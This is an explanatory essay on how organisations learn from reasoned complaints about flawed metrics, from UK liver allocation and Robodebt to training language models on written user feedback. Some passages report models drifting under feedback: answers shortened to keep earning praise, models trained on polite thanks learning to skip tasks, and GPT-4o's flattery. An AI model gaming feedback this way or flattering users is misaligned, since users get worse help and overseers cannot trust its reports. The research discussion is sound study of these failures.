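Until 2018, donated livers in Britain went first to a transplant centre based on the donor's location, and the centre then chose a patient by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Since March 2018, a national scheme has ranked most adults on the waiting list by a Transplant Benefit Score whenever a liver becomes available from a brain-dead donor, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as the patient's estimated five-year survival with that liver minus their estimated five-year survival without a transplant. The scheme is an optimiser, like the repair scheduler,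 and the score is its metric.

The five-year limit can reverse the ranking. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 more years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 more year without and 12 with. The younger patient would gain 37 years and the older one 11. But if the calculation counts only the first five years, the younger patient gains 2 years (5 minus 3) and the older one gains 4 (5 minus 1), so the older patient gets the liver.

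Walmsley (2015), in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*, objected to this on behalf of PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis. Doctors often diagnose this bile duct disease in people in their twenties or thirties, and a transplant is the only lifesaving treatment. Walmsley accepted that transplant benefit was the best basis for allocation in principle, but she argued that the five-year limit made the score a poor measure of that benefit because it left out most of what a younger patient would gain.

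Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the letter at length in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The letter also includes two moral claims on which reasonable people differ: that a long wait does more damage to a young person's career and family prospects, and that young people have not yet had the chance to live their lives. The argument about the limit, by contrast, is based on the designers' own aim of gaining years of life, and it shows that their formula departs from that aim. Anyone in the agency could have checked this argument with the arithmetic above, three years before the scheme began.

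The letter made a strong objection, but it changed nothing at the time. The designers had chosen five years because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up was not. The invented city relied on the word "closed" for much the same reason. Narayanan and colleagues could not find out why nobody acted on the letter, but they suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect would be. They also note that a 2024 paper listed the five-year limit among the algorithm's weaknesses without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

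In a reconstruction based partly on synthetic data, patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023 had a median score of 1,317 days if they were 60 or over and 706 days if they were 25 to 49, although standard measures of disease severity were the same in both groups. The formula predicts that with a transplant both groups would live for about 1,600 of the next 1,826 days. Without one, it predicts 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Because the five-year limit makes survival after surgery look the same for nearly everyone, the ranking depends almost entirely on the estimate of survival without a transplant, which may also be wrong. Narayanan and colleagues note the irony that the agency introduced the score largely to take survival after surgery into account.

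The agency's main figures gave it little reason to worry. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6% and 12% of adults who joined the list after the change died or became too ill for surgery within a year, depending on when they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before. Some periods were clearly better, but not all, and the pandemic disrupted several. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new scheme saves more lives than the old one. But they suspect this is because it judges need better and shares livers across regions, neither of which requires a five-year limit on benefit.

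BBC News, in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. That gap doesn't prove that the metric is wrong either, because a fair scheme might well treat older patients first if they really are likely to die sooner without a transplant. Walmsley's reason makes the gap suspicious because it identifies a part of the calculation that would produce such a gap even if the scheme ought to favour the young.

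#### Errors the agency corrected sooner

The agency was able to change the score. Its model of survival on the waiting list predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. For the first three years of the scheme, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The agency updated the estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after a discussion in the scheme's monitoring committee, it also removed the effect of being an inpatient from part of the model.

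In both instances the statisticians could keep the same target and adjust the numbers that predict it. The five-year limit is part of the target, so changing it means deciding again what the scheme is for and finding data on survival beyond five years. The repair scheduler has the same distinction between changing a weight and replacing "days until closed". An organisation with a good monitoring committee may fix many prediction errors without ever reconsidering what to predict.

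Even the charity became less sure of its objection. After the pandemic had disrupted transplants, PSC Support told patients that it had spoken to Professor Thorburn, a liver specialist who later worked on the review of the scheme, and had no reason to believe that people with the disease were at a disadvantage. The monitoring committee had raised no concerns about them. An organisation that counts current complaints would then have found the objection weaker than in 2015, although the formula still had its five-year limit.

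Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with several genetic conditions, brought the case to public attention. She had discovered by accident that a score would determine whether she got a liver. Narayanan and colleagues retell her story from a *Financial Times* investigation of November 2023. The health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand the calculation, and she had no way to appeal. She then found an online calculator that a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, had built with his team. With it she could see how age affected the score without understanding the formula's 28 variables.

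#### The 2025 review and its outcome

In March 2025 the British Liver Trust asked patients for their views for a formal review (*Your voice matters*, 2025). Seven patient organisations replied jointly in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which 103 people signed in a week. The organisations repeated that the limit underestimates the benefit for younger people, and pointed out that longer-term data now existed. They also asked the agency to publish the calculation in a form that patients could follow.

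Their reply included accounts from four patients, which raised the issue of quality of life, as Walmsley's arithmetic had not. One patient, who received a liver at 39, had waited more than three years and could do little but nap on the sofa: "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another had itched so badly that sleep was almost impossible. That patient was on a separate list that doesn't use the score, so the formula did not cause the wait. But the score counts only days of survival, so a day of constant itching counts the same as any other, and extending the calculation from five years to forty would not change that. The organisations admitted that quality of life is difficult to compare across diseases.

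By September the reviewers had drafted recommendations. In its *NLOS* response to the draft, the charity PSC Support welcomed a proposal that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, along with proposals for measures of quality of life, a public calculator and an appeals process. It also highlighted the review's finding that changes already agreed had gone unimplemented for more than five years, which suggests that persuading the people in charge does not ensure that anyone changes the software.

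Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December that the review was complete and that the work would move into implementation. NHS Blood and Transplant had statisticians working on the changes and was still preparing a replacement ten years and nine months after Walmsley's letter.

On December 2, 2026, the same agency announced a change to a different rule, giving children much higher priority for hearts from adult donors, starting the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). Doctors and families had protested that children were waiting five times longer than adults. The old rule placed children behind adults in the queue for those hearts, so the agency could fix it by changing the order. It didn't need to predict anything new, which may be one reason that changes to liver allocation are taking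 longer.

### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine had about 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine in its first allocation, and many more staff wanted them. It ranked people with a fixed formula, not one learned from data, that gave points for age, the rate of infection in their job or department, and the state's priorities. The resulting list included seven of the hospital's roughly 1,300 residents, the junior doctors who were treating many of its Covid-19 patients.

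Residents are mostly young, so they got few points for age. They also rotate between departments, so the formula had no single location from which to calculate their risk. The formula was supposed to represent the danger of catching or dying from the virus at work, but it did not directly measure whether a person spent the day in a room with infected patients. Some senior doctors who had been working from home did get places.

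The chief residents set this out in a letter to the hospital's leaders, and on December 18 residents protested in the building. The leaders apologised that day and promised to vaccinate the residents soon. According to the letter, the leaders had known about the problem since earlier in the week but had kept to the list. If so, they learned nothing new from the residents' reasons, and more likely changed course because of the protest.

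The residents hardly needed to give a reason to show that something had gone wrong, because nobody would defend a plan to protect front-line staff that covered only seven of 1,300 residents. Anyone who had counted the people on the list by job title would have seen the problem before the residents did. Their explanation was more useful for fixing the plan, because it showed why adding doses wouldn't help much if the ranking stayed the same. The residents also had leverage that few people on a transplant list have, because a hospital can't run without its junior doctors during a pandemic.

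### Robodebt

Australia pays many welfare benefits by the fortnight, and a person's entitlement depends on what they earned in that fortnight. From 2016 the government ran a national scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid. The scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office and, if the person didn't supply better records, spread it evenly over the year. It then compared this average with the income they had reported while on benefits.

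Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and receives benefits in the second half while correctly reporting no income. Her pay averages A$1,000 across the year's 26 fortnights. She therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she claimed benefits, and the agency sends her a debt notice. Averaging is accurate only for people whose pay hardly varies, which is unlikely for people who move on and off benefits.

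Many thousands of people responded with some version of "I wasn't working then", and by early 2017 they were publicising their cases under the slogan "Not My Debt". The Commonwealth Ombudsman and a Senate committee both investigated that year. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in individual cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings, so no higher court considered the question, and it continued to use averages for everyone else.

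Of the four cases, this one gives the least support to the idea that good reasons are enough. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was not consistent with the law. The complaints were numerous and public and gave the correct reason, but many went to staff whose job was to settle individual debts. People who found old payslips could get their own debts reduced, but the method stayed the same.

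The government had also planned its budget around the money the scheme would recover, and false debts added to that total just as real ones did. Correcting the method would have made the scheme look like a failure by its own measure. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. In May 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million on 470,000 debts. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

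### When a reason is necessary

The reason given in a complaint matters most when the bad result looks like what a good system would produce. A good chatbot would get plenty of thumbs up, a good liver scheme might well give priority to older patients who are close to death, and a good system for checking welfare payments would find a lot of debts. In each of these cases, somebody had to explain why the result wasn't a success. Stanford's list needed less explanation because no sensible plan would have produced it.

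The speed of correction seems to depend on other things, such as how hard the fix is and whether the organisation has a motive to make it. OpenAI could easily go back to a version it still had. Stanford could promise more doses. The transplant service has no spare livers, so every change that helps a young patient moves someone else down the list who also has a claim. In Australia, the body that would have had to admit the mistake also expected the money. An organisation can learn from a clear reason what to fix and still have no motive to fix it, and where the motive was missing, it took a lawsuit or newspaper coverage to get a response. Some governments try to supply that motive by requiring public bodies to answer objections.

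Four cases can't firmly establish any of this, and these four are a biased sample because each became famous. If an engineer reads a letter, agrees and quietly changes a metric, journalists are unlikely to hear of it. Newspapers also rarely report that an agency rejected a confident, well-argued complaint that turned out to be wrong. The famous cases therefore probably make publicity seem more important, and complainers more accurate, than they are.

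### Evidence from hospital complaints

Research on hospitals avoids some of this bias because it starts from ordinary complaints. In *Patient-Centered Insights* (2018), Alex Gillespie and Tom Reader, psychologists at the London School of Economics, analysed 1,110 written complaints from across England. Coders recorded the type of problem in each letter, its severity, the stage of care at which it occurred and the harm that followed. Different coders mostly agreed, which matters because the same letter may describe both a botched discharge and trouble with parking.

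Gillespie and Reader looked for "hot spots", where harm was frequent, and "blind spots", which hospitals find difficult to monitor. The blind spots included problems before admission and after discharge, minor failures across the whole system, and errors of omission, such as a test that nobody ordered. Staff can report only the incidents they notice. If three departments each assume that another will phone the patient, all three may see nothing wrong, but the patient knows that nobody phoned.

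This gives qualified support to the idea that complaints contain information that ordinary monitoring lacks. The researchers chose the blind spots because these are known to be hard to monitor, and showed that complaints describe them, but did not check whether the hospital's other records had missed the problem in each complaint. In a later study of 59 British hospitals, *Stakeholders in Safety*, Reader and Gillespie found that patients' reports of unsafe clinical behaviour helped to distinguish hospitals with higher death rates from those with lower ones. This is a correlation, but it makes the complaints harder to dismiss as trivial.

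Benjamin Ranard and colleagues compared reviews with a metric more directly in *Yelp Reviews of Hospital Care Can Supplement and Inform Traditional Surveys of the Patient Experience of Care* (2016). The standard American survey of hospital patients covers a fixed list of subjects, such as how well nurses communicated. The results affect what the government's Medicare programme pays a hospital, so managers have a reason to improve whatever the survey covers. Ranard and colleagues took about 17,000 Yelp reviews of 1,352 hospitals and used software to group words that tend to occur together into topics.

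The reviews covered 7 of the survey's 11 subjects and 12 that the survey left out. Those 12 included the cost of the visit, billing, the compassion of staff and the treatment of family members. Most of the topics with the strongest links to a good or bad review were not in the survey. A hospital could therefore improve its survey results while its patients grew angrier about their bills.

People who write Yelp reviews are not a random sample of patients, so the study can't show how common each concern is. It also can't show that the survey should include all 12 concerns. Parking might matter a lot to reviewers, but that doesn't mean Medicare should base payments on it. Neither Ranard's study nor those of Gillespie and Reader followed a complaint through to a changed metric. They are evidence that the reviews and letters contain the information, but the liver and Robodebt cases suggest that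 this is the easiest part of the process.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

People can also object, with reasons, to the removal of something that may be bad for them. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some said the new model broke routines they had built around the old one, and others said its answers were curt and cold. A number wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

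These users mostly missed warmth and encouragement, which are closely related to the flattery that OpenAI had just spent months trying to reduce. They were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier. But the same answer can seem supportive to one person and flattering to another, and the difference may depend on whether the plan under discussion was any good.

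The users' objections were specific and sincere, and they named something that OpenAI's measures of a better model had apparently missed, so they met the standard from the dark streetlamp example. But "it's the only one that listens to me" fits two explanations about equally well. The model may have been giving a lonely person something valuable, or it may have made that person dependent on a machine's approval. If both kinds of user write the same thing, even a thousand such sentences would do little to show which explanation is right.

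Nobody's feelings affect whether a streetlamp is lit, but a user who says a chatbot is good for her is reporting a feeling that the chatbot may have helped produce. She is still the best authority on what she enjoys and on what she lost when it was removed. Finding out whether it was good for her would require looking at other things, such as whether she sleeps and sees her friends, and perhaps asking the friends. They are affected too, but few of them would have had reason to write to OpenAI about a change of model.

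The protesters also had a separate good point, which was that OpenAI had withdrawn something people relied on without warning them. Doing that can be wrong even when the decision to retire the product is right, and a reader who files all such letters under "wants the old model back" will miss the distinction. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, it gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure doesn't show which of them the model was helping.

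## Training a language model on written feedback

Suppose the invented city adds a chatbot that tells residents about their repairs. A resident asks about her streetlamp, and the chatbot replies that a crew finished the job on Tuesday. She writes back, "It's still dark. Ask me before you tell me it's fixed." Training the chatbot on messages like hers could improve its answers, and it might start checking with residents before calling a job finished. But this training wouldn't change the scheduler, which would still minimise the days until a crew marks a job closed.

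Researchers have several ways to train language models on written feedback without first turning it into a score. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine those probabilities. Most models can already read a correction and try again, but the correction doesn't affect anyone else's conversation. The training is meant to change the weights so that the next person gets the better answer without having to complain first.

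### Training on a rewritten answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tried this on summaries of Reddit posts. Their method works like this:

1. A model summarises a post.
2. A paid annotator describes the summary's most important shortcoming, in any form.
3. A model reads the post, the summary and the criticism, and writes five new summaries.
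4. A model picks the new summary that best takes account of the criticism.
5. The researchers train a model to write the chosen summary from the post alone.

The last step leaves out the criticism, so the model learns to write the improved summary without it. With up to 5,000 posts, this worked at least as well as training on summaries that people had written. The best results came from combining written feedback with people's preferences. The researchers trained a second model on people's choices between pairs of summaries, then used it to pick the best of 64 summaries by the first model. Evaluators rated the results roughly even with good human summaries, preferring them about 50.8% of the time.

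Picking the best rewrite was difficult. When a model judged whether each rewrite dealt with the criticism, its choice beat a random rewrite 56% of the time, but the longest rewrite beat a random one 65% of the time. An earlier technique, which chose the rewrite whose wording was closest to the criticism, did no better than chance. Scheurer and colleagues believe it had worked before because the researchers had written the criticism themselves, whereas a large group of annotators phrases criticism in many more ways. Complaints from the public would presumably vary even more.

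The method also needs a model that can follow a correction. In one test, a model had to remove up to three named words from a sentence containing up to ten offensive ones. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.2% of the time. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the first version of this work, reported the same gap. The model size needed has since fallen a lot, and researchers now use similar ideas on models with 4 to 8 billion weights.

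### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that skips the rewriting. A model answers a question, and a second model, GPT-5-nano, comments on the answer. The researchers then put the comment in front of the question and train the first model to produce the same answer. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns that they go with comments like "unclear and disorganized". After training, a user can put praise in front of a new question, and the model will write the kind of answer that usually gets such praise.

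If x is the question, o an answer and c a comment, the trained model approximates

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o),

where π_ref(o | x) is the probability that the original model would give the answer, and p(c | x, o) is the probability that the answer would earn the comment. This is Bayes' rule again. Suppose the original model gives a muddled answer 80% of the time and a clear one 20% of the time, and reviewers write "clear and correct" about 5% of the muddled answers and 60% of the clear ones. The two products are 0.04 and 0.12, so a model that has to earn "clear and correct" should give the clear answer 75% of the time.

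In a second stage, the model answers new questions with praise in front of them, and GPT-5-nano comments on its answers. If GPT-5-nano criticizes an answer that was supposed to earn praise, the researchers train the model to associate that answer with the criticism.

On five sets of maths problems, the original model averaged 27.0% correct. The first stage raised this to 28.8% and the second to 38.7%. GRPO, a standard method that gives each answer a numerical reward and makes the above-average answers more likely, reached 38.4%, so training on written feedback worked about as well as training on numerical rewards. The trained model had learned what the comments meant. On one of the sets, it got 68.5% right with praise before the question but only 17.1% with harsh criticism, compared with 63.8% for the original model.

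The method still relied partly on numbers. The researchers used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise, and in the first stage they chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. They also tried comments written like an ordinary user's ("I'm not completely sure about the logic"), which lowered accuracy from 35.3% to 32.8% in a smaller run. That is a modest loss, but GPT-5-nano wrote these comments too, and real users can be wrong as well as vague.

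Praise can itself become a target, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Some of the comments called answers concise. When the model generated answers meant to earn that comment, they were shorter, so they earned it again, and further training shortened them more. Average length kept falling and training became unstable until Luo and colleagues removed comments about length. Nobody had chosen brevity as a metric, and each comment may have been fair to the answer it described.

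### Self-distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation both are the same model, except that the teacher has read the feedback. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message as the feedback, whatever it says. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO as the answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only."

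The method goes back over the original answer token by token. At each point it compares the probabilities that the model gave at the time with those it gives after reading the complaint. Training then reduces the difference:

L(θ) = Σᵢ KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄_θ(· | x, o, y_<i) ).

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the answer, y_<i is the part of it before token i, and o is now the user's next message. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The bar over the second π means that training keeps the teacher fixed and moves only the student towards it.

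For a single token, the update depends on

Aᵢ = log [ π_θ(yᵢ | x, o, y_<i) / π_θ(yᵢ | x, y_<i) ].

Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 before reading the complaint and 0.03 after reading it. Then A is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, and training makes the comma much less likely. If the probability of "YES" went from 0.50 to 0.55, its A is about 0.1, and training barely changes its probability. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the part that was right. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, the values of A stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

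Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 logged conversations between real people and older versions of ChatGPT. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, improved on all five of their main tests, usually by one to three points. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on a general test of helpfulness but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding questions. The researchers had chosen conversations in which users reacted to the answers. When trained on a random sample instead, Qwen3-8B gained less and got slightly worse at the hard questions. Training Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers cut its helpfulness score to 18.9, so the improvement must have come from the users' replies and not from imitating ChatGPT.

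#### Compared with training on rewards alone

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, compared self-distillation with ordinary reward training directly. A model attempts a problem, a larger model criticises the attempt, and the first model tries again. Training makes good second attempts more likely as a response to the original question, by moving the weights in the direction of

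E[ A · ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) ], with A = R(x₀, y₁) − b.

Here x₀ is the question, y₁ is the second attempt, R is its reward (1 if correct and 0 if not, for puzzles and maths), and b is the average reward of the first attempts. The choice of b makes a large difference. Suppose 30% of first attempts are correct, and all second attempts are correct after the criticism. If b were the average reward of the second attempts, A would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from the corrections. Using the average of the first attempts gives A = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

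The table shows Song and colleagues' results for an 8-billion-parameter model that was given no criticism during testing. The figures are shares of correct answers, except for the stories, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.802 |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.830 |
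| Competition maths (MATH500) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.548 |
| Harder competition maths (AIME 2024) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.088 |
| Short stories (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 |

The gains are very large on puzzles and small on maths. Letting the model see criticism during reward training was not enough. On the logic puzzles, this gave a score of 0.352, slightly below the result with no criticism at all. The model had learned to respond to criticism, which did not help when it received none. Replacing the criticism with only a statement of whether the first attempt was correct also removed much of the benefit of self-distillation, so the content of the criticism mattered.

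But the critic had 235 billion weights, about 30 times as many as the model it was teaching. Part of the improvement probably came from the critic's greater expertise, which a resident with a dark streetlamp can't offer. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), however, the teacher can be the same model as the student, with access to the correct solution or the results of hidden tests, and it gives hints without revealing the answer. A critic therefore doesn't have to be more capable than the model if it has information the model lacks, as the resident does because she can see the lamp.

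Klissarov and colleagues also tested whether strong models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could use such hints without extra training. The models solved more problems with each hint, but still failed many hard ones after several hints. When a user told one leading model to be concise, it promised to be concise in future but didn't shorten the answer it had already given. Training on conversations with a teacher brought the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash almost level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model after it has read the feedback, so there is nothing useful to distil if reading an objection doesn't improve the answer.

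### When one remark changes too much

A user tells a model, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The model drops them from those emails, but also from birthday messages to the user's friends. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) call this overgeneralisation in *RLVF*. They found it even when they only put the remark in the model's instructions, without changing its weights. Among the methods they compared, those that made models follow a remark most faithfully also tended to change the models' behaviour most where the remark didn't apply.

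Their remedy, C3PO, teaches the model where a remark applies and where it doesn't. Suppose the remark asks for code without explanations in reply to specific questions about Python programming. C3PO assembles three sets of prompts:

- In scope, such as a request to write a basic queue in Python. The model answers normally, then revises its answer to follow the remark.
- Near scope, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The question mentions Python, but a reply with nothing but code would be useless.
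- Out of scope, such as when the Haitian revolution began.

GPT-4 writes the first two sets, and the third comes from an existing collection. Training then minimises

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near scope).

The first term uses direct preference optimisation to make the revised answer more likely relative to the original. The other two train the model to keep giving its original answers, with strengths set by λ₁ and λ₂. In tests with feedback from people and GPT-4, C3PO reduced overgeneralisation by 30% while following the feedback about as well as a model that had it in its instructions.

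The near-scope prompts are clever because without them a model could easily learn to separate prompts about Python from prompts about Haiti by looking for the word "Python". But GPT-4 has to guess a remark's scope from a single sentence, which may not state it. The resident's remark "Send a lift" certainly doesn't apply to potholes, but it might apply to her lamp, to every tall lamp or to every job that needs special equipment. The most important point in her letter, that crews can close jobs without finishing them, applies to all repairs. A program that applies remarks narrowly could keep the city from sending lift trucks to potholes, but it could also keep the city from learning about this broader problem.

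Personal taste raises a similar problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on messages from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 messages, its answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed, the model's style soon reversed too. Such adaptation is useful if each person has a private copy of the model, but if everyone shared one copy, one person's preference for short answers would shorten the answers everyone else gets.

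### The dispute over real users' words

Paid annotators and AI critics stay on the subject and usually understand it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found feedback from ordinary users much harder to learn from. They took conversations in which a user seemed unhappy with an answer and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements, one from the original question alone and the other from the question, the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained smaller models on one kind of replacement or the other.

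On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions that people wrote for testing, the replacements that used the complaints gave better results in three of four comparisons and practically the same result in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer, more complex questions from real users, they gave worse results in all four. One model scored 31.8 there after training on replacements that used the complaints and 51.7 after training on those that ignored them.

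Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants. A complaint often adds a wish that wasn't in the question, such as a label on the vertical axis of a chart. A model that trains on the improved answer may learn to add things nobody asked for, which would hurt it on tasks that consist of following instructions closely. Another possible cause is that the software missed or misread many complaints. In conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

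Users sometimes praised a model for giving a harmful answer it should have refused, partly to encourage more such answers. This is one reason the researchers concentrated on complaints.

#### The evidence that complaints do help

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that users' words are useful and that the usual tests fail to show it. They took good answers and had a large model insert a single error into each. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive users from a database became an instruction to delete all users. The same model and a separate small one then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix them. The explanation raised the share of answers repaired from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one.

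A further test varied how much detail the user gave. The small model repaired 49.2% of a sample with no feedback, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, 65.9% when told what the problem was, and 80.8% when told how to fix it. A complaint without reasons therefore improved the repair rate, and adding reasons improved it further. However, the explanations were always correct, because the model that inserted each error also wrote the explanation.

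On 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the large model resolved 70% of the issues without the feedback and 89% with it. The small model improved from 26% to 53%. These gains are substantial but need two qualifications.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove feedback that wouldn't apply to all future users with the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given a good reason to change the recipe for them, but not for everyone. The model kept 47.9% of the feedback, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% of them. So around half of these real complaints concerned what one user wanted, and a system trained on all of them would learn a good deal of personal taste.

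The second concerns how they decided that an issue was resolved. An AI judge read the feedback and checked whether the new answer had dealt with it. For the inserted errors, this measure agreed well with people's assessments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For real conversations, kappa was only 0.24 on 63 examples. The researchers call the measure an approximation there, partly because a user who says "that's wrong" hasn't said what would be right. The measure also favours the model that has read the feedback, since it tests whether the answer did what the user asked, even if the user was wrong to ask for it.

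#### AI judges that miss corrections

Developers often ask an AI judge which of two answers is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested one such judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the real cases in which only the answer written with feedback had resolved the issue. A good judge should always prefer that answer. Gemini preferred it in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one, with ties counted as errors. It did better on the inserted errors, at 54.6% and 80.9%.

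Part of the explanation is that models that had read the feedback mostly changed the content of an answer, whereas models without it focused more on tone and layout, which the judge tended to reward. The judge was also worse at recognising corrections that a model could not have made unaided. When the large model judged the small model's answers, it picked the right one in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the fault without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it would have needed the feedback. An AI judge is most likely to overlook an improvement when the objection contains something the model doesn't know, which is also when the objection is most valuable.

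The 34% and 54% figures are less certain than they look because the measure with a kappa of 0.24 was also used to select the cases. If it wrongly marked some answers as resolved, the judge may have been right to reject them. The results for inserted errors are more reliable, and the judge still failed to prefer the only correct answer from the large model almost half the time.

The judge also had to choose without seeing the user's complaint. Liu and colleagues had measured how much this matters in their own comparison. Their automatic scorer preferred the replacement that used the complaint in only 19% of cases when it was given just the original question, and in 48% when it was also given the complaint. Even 48% only puts the two replacements about level, but the increase shows that a scorer can badly underrate an answer when it isn't told what was wrong with the previous one.

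Biased judges could explain some of the disagreement between the two studies, though probably not all of it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps to repair the answer that provoked it. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on such repairs leads to better answers to other people's questions, which is harder and closer to what a city or company would want. Don-Yehiya's team expects its findings to hold for training too, but didn't train anything. The gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues got from real conversations suggest that training can work, at least when it adjusts individual tokens rather than copying whole rewritten answers. Those gains were mostly small, and different models could also account for them.

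### Learning from thanks

A company might prefer a model that keeps learning from its users every day. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this with models small enough to run on a phone. In the main experiments, a model attempted 30 tasks each day in an imitation online shop and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the true outcome decided which attempts were accepted, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it improved for several days and then lost most of its gains.

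Kongsilp then built a separate model to judge each attempt from the user's reaction. One version scored politeness as approval. In one case, a simulated shopper asked for loafers and the model bought nothing, but the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The judge gave the attempt its top mark, and the model trained on it. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, ending with a model that hardly ever bought anything. A night's training in these runs might contain only a handful of attempts, so one or two bad ones could make up most of it.

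The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although nearly all the attempts they had learned from were successful. Kongsilp doesn't know why. There were only about two such attempts a day, but the small number alone may not explain the drop, since runs in another experiment had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

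The result most relevant to complaints came from a customer service test in which simulated customers thanked the model even though they couldn't see whether it had changed their booking. The judge read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4% on its test tasks in 30 days. The thanks caused only part of that drop, because the same model also fell to 13% when it trained only on true successes.

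The study used only simulated users and tiny models, and in the shop the models mainly learned to complete a purchase. The customer service result would still apply to any model, because a user's reaction can't contain information that the user doesn't have. A resident can check a lamp by looking at it, but someone who asks the city's chatbot to log a cable fault can't see the city's database, and may well thank the chatbot for a report it never filed.

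### Better answers under the same metric

None of these experiments shows an organisation learning from written feedback that its metric was wrong. In several of them, the metric was fixed. Song and colleagues use criticism to help a model earn a predefined reward, and Klissarov and colleagues reward a correct final answer. That is sensible for maths, where a correct answer is the goal. But if the answer key were wrong, the criticism would help the model reproduce the key's mistakes.

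In a more realistic case, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping assistant on logs from a real online shop in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*. In the first stage, the assistant earned a higher reward for ranking the product the customer eventually bought closer to the top of its list. In the second, it learned through self-distillation from what customers said, including explicit criticism and comparisons between products. They report better recommendations and more helpful replies.

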